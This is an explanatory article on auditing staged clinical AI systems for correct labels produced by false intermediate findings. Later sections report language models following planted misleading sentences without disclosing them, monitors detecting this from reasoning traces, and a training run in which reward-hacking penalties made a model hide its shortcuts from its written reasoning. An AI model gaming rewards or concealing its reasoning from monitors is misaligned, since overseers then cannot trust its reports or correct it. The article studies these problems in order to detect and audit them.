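In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Even among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count, the ratings were 1.71 and 0.96. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so the effect is partly a matter of principle and not just a mistake.

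Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, or when a series of similar decisions reveals the odds. A hospital that cannot inspect a system's findings may have little other evidence. Outcome bias arises when people already have the relevant information and still let the outcome change their judgement. Once researchers know that a subtype was false, a correct tier should not raise their opinion of the stage that produced the subtype.

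A false trigger is more like a *near-miss* than like a risky operation. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that ended in success, failure or a near-miss. Participants rated managers whose missions narrowly escaped failure about as highly as successful managers, and much more highly than managers whose missions failed. In further experiments, people who learned of a near-miss tended to feel safer and choose a riskier option. If developers treat false triggers with correct labels as successes, they may likewise trust the system more after an event that should have worried them.

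The way an organisation is run can reduce this effect. Design World describes research on problems recorded during NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that NASA was more likely to recognise near-misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The research used historical records, so other changes at NASA may have contributed.

In US aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send NASA confidential reports of unsafe events, including those that hurt nobody. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. These protections give staff a reason to report errors that had no consequences, which they could otherwise keep to themselves. The reports reveal hazards, but because reporting is voluntary, they cannot be used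 to measure how often those hazards occur.

Blood transfusion services have a rule that fits false triggers almost exactly. Britain's reporting scheme, Serious Hazards of Transfusion, classifies events by what went wrong, so it counts an error when a patient receives blood meant for someone else, even if the blood happens to be compatible.

A hospital could record false triggers in the same way, but only if someone notices them. Staff can recognise a misdirected unit of blood by the other patient's name on it, but they would discover a false p53abn finding only if a second test of the tumour contradicted the first.

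## How should an audit separate correct outcomes from correct reasoning?

An audit can separate correct outcomes from correct reasoning by independently testing a system's findings, even for patients who received the right final label, and then checking how each false finding would affect a lower-risk patient. The main safety rates that Dai and colleagues report for EndoGov cannot separate them because they measure whether the system follows its rules, not whether the findings that trigger those rules are true.

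### Safety rates that leave out false triggers

Dai and colleagues call a tier that breaks a hard rule a *logic violation*. Their basic measure is the logic-violation rate, or LVR:

LVR = (1 / *N*) × Σ I(*c* = 1) × I(*y* ≠ *y*_rule)

*N* is the number of patients with a trigger, and the sum runs over all patients. For each patient, *c* is 1 if a hard rule applies, *y* is the tier she received and *y*_rule is the tier the rule requires. I(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

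The *conditional* rate, C-LVR, covers only patients whose trigger reached the rules. The *end-to-end* rate, E2E-LVR, is meant to cover the whole system:

E2E-LVR = (missed triggers with a wrong final tier) / *N*

In the separate audit of 212 patients with POLEmut or p53abn tumours, C-LVR was 0% and E2E-LVR was 5/212, or 2.4%. The same audit found 19 detection errors:

| Detection error | Number | Final tier | Counted in E2E-LVR? |
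|---|---|---|---|
| Missed trigger | 5 | Wrong | Yes |
| Missed trigger | 6 | Right | No |
| False trigger | 8 | Right (assumed) | No |

Only five of the 19 errors count toward the 2.4% figure. The table is based on the assumption, unconfirmed in the paper, that the eight false triggers are the eight false p53abn findings that reportedly led to the correct tier. E2E-LVR would still be 2.4% if all eight had led to the wrong tier, because the formula includes only patients who really have a trigger.

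C-LVR may even count false triggers as successes. Dai and colleagues report a C-LVR of 0.93% on the main test, from two violations among 224 patients. But two in 224 is 0.89%. The reported figure matches two in 215, the number of patients whom the *POLE* rule and the general p53abn rule decided. Nine of those 215 had false findings. If 215 is the real denominator, C-LVR counted all nine as correct because the system had faithfully applied a rule to each.

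A system can also have a perfect C-LVR and poor accuracy. In one comparison, GPT-4o chose each tier by itself and a program then enforced the hard rules. The combination had a C-LVR of 0% but assigned the right tier to only 52.9% of patients.

### Choosing patients and checking each stage

As an invented example of a fuller audit, suppose a hospital has used a system like EndoGov for 1,000 patients with endometrial cancer. Clinicians who have not seen the system's output assign each patient a reference tier. The system's tier matches theirs for 950 patients and differs for 50.

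The auditors also need reference labels for the patients' subtypes. A laboratory that doesn't know what the system reported can sequence *POLE* and *TP53* and stain the tissue for p53 and the mismatch repair proteins. Retesting all 1,000 tumours would be expensive, so the auditors retest all 50 patients with wrong tiers and a random 190, or one in five, of the 950 with right tiers. They need the second group because coincidentally correct labels occur only among patients with right tiers.

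Auditors should also establish which program produced each finding. Dai and colleagues credit EndoGov's RNA route with recognising 94% of NSMP tumours. Elsewhere they report that RNA matching alone identified the right subtype only 9.1% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing among the four subtypes at random. An auditor would need to explain that difference before attributing any finding to the RNA route.

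Auditors should write their scoring rules before they see the results. If they later change the rules, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* advises them to keep the original ratings and rescore every affected case. To measure how well raters agree, they should then have the raters apply the final rules to cases that nobody has scored.

### Filling in the table by subgroup

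The laboratory finds eight wrong subtypes among the 190 retested patients whose tiers were correct. Seven are among the 48 patients with advanced cancer or an aggressive tumour type, and one is among the other 142. Each of these 190 represents five patients, so the auditors multiply the counts by five, then add the 50 failures to get the number of patients in each of the four combinations of finding and label.

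| | Advanced or aggressive | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding right, label right | 205 | 705 | 910 |
| Finding wrong, label right | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Finding right, label wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Finding wrong, label wrong | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Label accuracy | 96.0% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of the findings | 84.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |

The hospital should report two rates from this table. About 4.2% of the correct labels (40 of 950) were correct by coincidence, although the sample is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Of the wrong findings, 57% (40 of 70) still led to the correct label.

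The second rate is so high because of the advanced group, where 35 of 40 wrong findings still came with a correct label, compared with five of 30 among the other patients.

Label accuracy alone would have misled the hospital, because it is slightly higher in the advanced group, where the system's findings are wrong four times as often. An auditor who examined only the 50 failures would have found 30 wrong findings, fewer than half the estimated total, with 25 of them outside the advanced group.

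### Replaying the false finding on low-risk patients

The seven coincidences in the advanced group were all false p53abn findings in patients who belonged in the high tier anyway. The eighth coincidence was a false MMRd finding in a patient with a grade 3 tumour, whose tier was intermediate with or without that finding.

To see what a false p53abn finding does in other cases, the auditors take the records of 300 low-risk NSMP patients whom the system had placed correctly. They change the subtype to p53abn, keep the other facts the same and run the system again. If 180 of the tumours had grown into the muscle, EndoGov's printed rules would move those patients to the high tier and the other 120 to high-intermediate.

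The auditors could predict these results from the rule table, but they should still run the software because it may not follow the table. Some cases also need several runs because the language model on EndoGov's soft path may give varying outputs. Dai and colleagues ran 50 cases three times with the model's randomness set to zero and got identical results.

A replay must also update any other facts that the false finding would change. Under the 2023 staging system, for example, a p53abn finding can raise the stage. If the auditors changed the subtype but kept the old stage, they would test a combination that the hospital's records would never contain.

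The replay and the retests measure, respectively, the damage when the error occurs and how often it occurs. Among the 50 failures, the laboratory identified 12 low-risk patients with a false p53abn finding. An estimated 14% of patients in the advanced group had one. If the error became as common among the 300 low-risk patients, about 42 would receive the wrong tier.

### Rating the harm and choosing a response

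Two clinicians then independently rate each kind of wrong label from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm), based on the treatment that would follow. A third settles any differences. For the 30 patients with both a wrong finding and a wrong label, the results might be:

| Error | Change of tier | Patients | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False p53abn, muscle invasion | Low to high | 7 | 3 |
| False p53abn, no muscle invasion | Low to high-intermediate | 5 | 2 |
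| False MMRd | Low to intermediate | 5 | 1 |
| Missed p53abn | High to intermediate or low | 8 | 3 |
| False POLEmut | High to low | 5 | 3 |

The hospital can respond by repairing the system, referring some patients for a second check or restricting what the system may decide.

If the auditors can find the cause, the best response is to fix it. In this example, the hospital should look for the cause of the false p53abn findings in patients with advanced disease even though no tier changed, because the subtype can also affect the choice of drugs and clinical trials. The auditors need to repeat the audit after a repair, because if two errors had been cancelling each other out, fixing one will expose the other.

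Referral works if a second test can catch the error. Suppose the system reported p53abn for 60 patients outside the advanced group, and 12 of those findings were false. Repeating the p53 test for all 60 before treatment would take five tests for each error caught. It would not help the eight patients whose p53abn tumours the system missed. To find them, the hospital would have to test patients with an NSMP result.

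Restricting a system's use makes sense when its errors are dangerous and nobody can yet explain them. The five patients with false POLEmut findings had high-risk cancers, but the system's output would have led doctors to withhold treatment. All five were in the advanced group, so the hospital could stop using the *POLE* rule to assign tiers in that group until someone finds the cause.

### Referral by detection source

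Dai and colleagues simulated a referral policy based on how EndoGov had obtained the subtype. EndoGov would decide alone only if the subtype came from direct DNA results, and a human would review every other case. On the main test of 541 patients, EndoGov would have decided 66.9% of cases alone, with 98.6% accuracy.

The policy would have sent 26 of the 31 wrong tiers to a human and left five among the cases the system decided. About 179 patients would have needed a review, or roughly seven for each error referred. Referral based on the system's estimated probabilities was not useful because the system was overconfident. Dai and colleagues also suggest a narrower policy of referring an RNA case only if its two closest subtypes match almost equally well.

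The paper is inconsistent about which route produced the twelve false triggers. A reviewer would have seen all twelve if they came from RNA, and none if they came from direct test results. The 98.6% accuracy can't show which would have happened, because at least eleven of the twelve labels were right and the figure would be almost the same either way. A hospital that adopts such a policy should therefore measure how many false findings it refers, as well as how many wrong labels.

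### When the intermediate step is written reasoning

A language model may produce paragraphs of reasoning instead of a field containing "p53abn". Auditors can check each statement, but those statements may not have caused the answer. The answer may have depended on something missing from the text, and a finding that appears in the text may have had no effect.

According to *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, testing whether a correct answer came from correct reasoning requires an experiment in which the researcher alters the evidence or the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Asking the model is not a substitute, because Zeng and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that models often mispredicted how a change to a prompt would affect their own answers.

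Suppose an auditor changes a p53 result from abnormal to normal and asks the model for the tier again, several times:

| | Tier changes | Tier stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning cites the p53 result** | The result probably influenced the tier | Another fact was enough, or the model cited the result without using it |
| **Reasoning does not cite it** | The result had a hidden influence | The result probably made no difference for this patient |

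The auditor should include patients with early, low-grade tumours, for whom the p53 result ought to decide the tier. A stage III patient belongs in the high tier whatever her p53 result, so the auditor cannot tell from her case whether the model uses p53 results properly.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. In one version, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In another, it only asserted that the wrong option was correct. They compared the model's full written reasoning, called its *trace*, with the response the user sees. The trace was not available for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model.

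| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after an invented claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Share of those silent responses that had followed it | 88% | 72% | 61% |

The last two rows come from a subset of 1,153 questions. The bare assertion was more persuasive than the invented evidence, and the models' responses mentioned it less often. For the two models whose full traces were published, the traces mentioned the misleading sentence much more often than the responses did, omitting it in 2–6% of cases.

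The researchers also tried sentences that pointed to the right option. Every model then chose that option more than 88% of the time, including the DeepSeek model, which had been right only 47% of the time without such a hint. Many of its extra right answers must have depended on the hint. In a hospital, the hint might be an earlier doctor's diagnosis in the patient's notes. A model that copies it will look accurate as long as the earlier doctor was right.

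A trace can also carry an influence without any explicit mention of it. Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model followed the misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The model often still chose the wrong option, so the partial reasoning must have led to that choice.

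The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace with an invented claim, and nearly three-quarters of the way through with a bare assertion. The experiment used one small model. It also had no comparison with ordinary traces, so the later rise may partly reflect how the model normally settles on an answer.

The researchers also tested whether an AI monitor could identify the corrupted decisions. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's reasoning trace, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% from responses alone. The leading companies withhold full traces, so a hospital that buys one of their models may be able to audit only its responses.

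### Marking schemes can miss a planted error

Many evaluations of medical AI score written answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores drop when an answer contains a clinical error. They planted a single error, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason to avoid a drug, in each of a set of AI-written answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. The scores often did not change. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dose error scored about the same as the safe version.

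Rubrics worked best when they named the facts to check. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues compared 490 correct answers with matching false ones and measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. With detailed rubrics, the result for the hardest errors was 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, the result fell to 0.662 and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

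A rubric for a staged system should include a criterion for each finding that can determine the decision. For example, "The p53 result matches the laboratory report" would catch a false p53abn result, as long as the laboratory report is right, while "The reasoning is clinically sound" is too vague to catch it.

### Training can make shortcuts harder to see

Reading a model's reasoning is less useful if training has taught the model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the penalty for *reward hacking* (earning the reward without properly doing the task) also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

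During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was disappearing.

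In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Auditors who plan to rely on a model's written reasoning can ask its supplier whether training rewarded or penalised the content of that reasoning.

### Reviewing individual failures

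Unlike an audit, which examines many cases at once, a failure review reconstructs a single case. Surgeons have long held *morbidity and mortality conferences*, where they discuss what went wrong without assigning blame. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a similar review for clinical AI.

The review begins when someone reports an error or near-miss. Staff fill in a standard form, preserve the evidence and bring together a panel that includes clinicians and computing specialists. The panel assigns each corrective action to a named person with a deadline. It also classifies the event in four parts:

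- the *trigger*, which here means the circumstance that exposed the weakness, and not an intermediate output
- the *mechanism*, or how the system or the way people used it created a risk
- the *clinical pathway*, or how the patient's care was affected
- the *corrective action*

In one of five illustrative cases, a new patient asks for a refill of methotrexate, an arthritis drug, and her pill bottle says to take it daily. Patients with arthritis normally take the drug weekly, and clinicians recognise daily dosing as a dangerous error, but the AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommended the daily dose. The trigger was incomplete records combined with the wrong instruction on the bottle, and the mechanism was the model's deference to that instruction. The proposed corrections include an automatic check of dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review.

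Such a review could overlook unsafe behaviour that produces a correct result. If the bottle in this case had correctly said "weekly" and the model had copied it without checking, nobody would have reported the recommendation, even though the model's behaviour would have been just as unsafe for the next patient.

The proposed form would have the same difficulty with a false trigger, because it records the system's output and the output that would have been safe, which are identical when the label is correct by coincidence. A hospital could fix this by adding the intermediate outputs and their reference labels to the form. It could also require a review whenever a later test contradicts a finding, even if the tier was right.

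Mui and colleagues expect some reviews to lack the software version, the model's instructions or the logs. In those cases, the panel should still classify the event and, where relevant, record the missing information as a weakness in how the hospital manages the system. For EndoGov's RNA route, keeping the match scores for all four subtypes would help a reviewer see whether p53abn scored only slightly higher than NSMP.

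No hospital has yet tested the proposal prospectively. Two clinicians classified the five cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both co-wrote the paper, and all five cases involve clear medication errors. Mui and colleagues also warn that staff are more likely to report a near-miss if they realise AI contributed to it.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act does not specifically require a medical system to log the output of every stage, so a supplier could record each tier without the subtype behind it. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

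Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is short for cancer care, where the European guideline defines risk by recurrences over five years. If a tumour comes back after three years and a new test contradicts the original subtype, the hospital may no longer have the log.

American rules require medical device manufacturers to report a malfunction, even one that hurt nobody, if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A false trigger with a correct label could meet that test, since the same error might seriously harm a different patient. But the manufacturer would first have to learn that the trigger was false, and the rule does not require routine checks of each stage.

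### Costs and limits

Replaying false findings takes little time or money. EndoGov decides a hard-path case in milliseconds without using a language model, and Dai and colleagues report that a soft-path case takes about four seconds and costs about half a US cent on average. At that rate, 1,000 soft-path replays would take just over an hour and cost about five dollars.

Reference labels are the most expensive part of the audit. In EndoGov's main test, 12 of 510 correct labels followed a false trigger, so at that rate auditors would have to retest about 43 patients with correct labels to find each coincidence. They can reduce that number by testing a larger share of the patients for whom coincidences are likely, such as those with a p53abn finding and an advanced stage, and then weighting the results to match the whole group.

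Auditing takes more work when the system or the guideline changes. Dai and colleagues estimate that updating EndoGov for a revised guideline would take three to five working days, including tests and clinical approval. Auditors should repeat the replays after each update, because a new rule can turn a harmless false finding into a harmful one. They can keep their reference subtypes, but clinicians may have to reassign the reference tiers.

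Experts also disagree, especially about harm. Farrow and colleagues had two clinical reviewers assess each of 117 planted errors. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the errors. If they had chosen at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on about 68%, so their agreement was barely better than chance. Most of the disagreement concerned four of the 13 types of error.

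A hospital should not base a decision to repair or restrict a system on one clinician's harm rating. Auditors can reduce disagreement by asking a narrower question, such as which treatment the guideline recommends for each tier, before asking how harmful the difference would be. They should also report still-disputed cases separately, because labeling each one "right" or "wrong" would make the results look more certain than they are.

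Some systems have no readable intermediate stages. A neural network may turn a tissue image directly into a risk tier, without first predicting a subtype that a laboratory could check. Auditors can still compare its accuracy across subgroups and alter parts of the image to see whether the tier changes. But they cannot count how many of its correct labels are coincidental, because there is no intermediate output to test.

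A hospital could ask the supplier to make such a network report a subtype alongside the tier, but the tier might not depend on the reported subtype. To find out, an auditor would have to change the network's internal representation of the subtype and see whether the tier changes too. In a system like EndoGov, the same test only requires editing one field.
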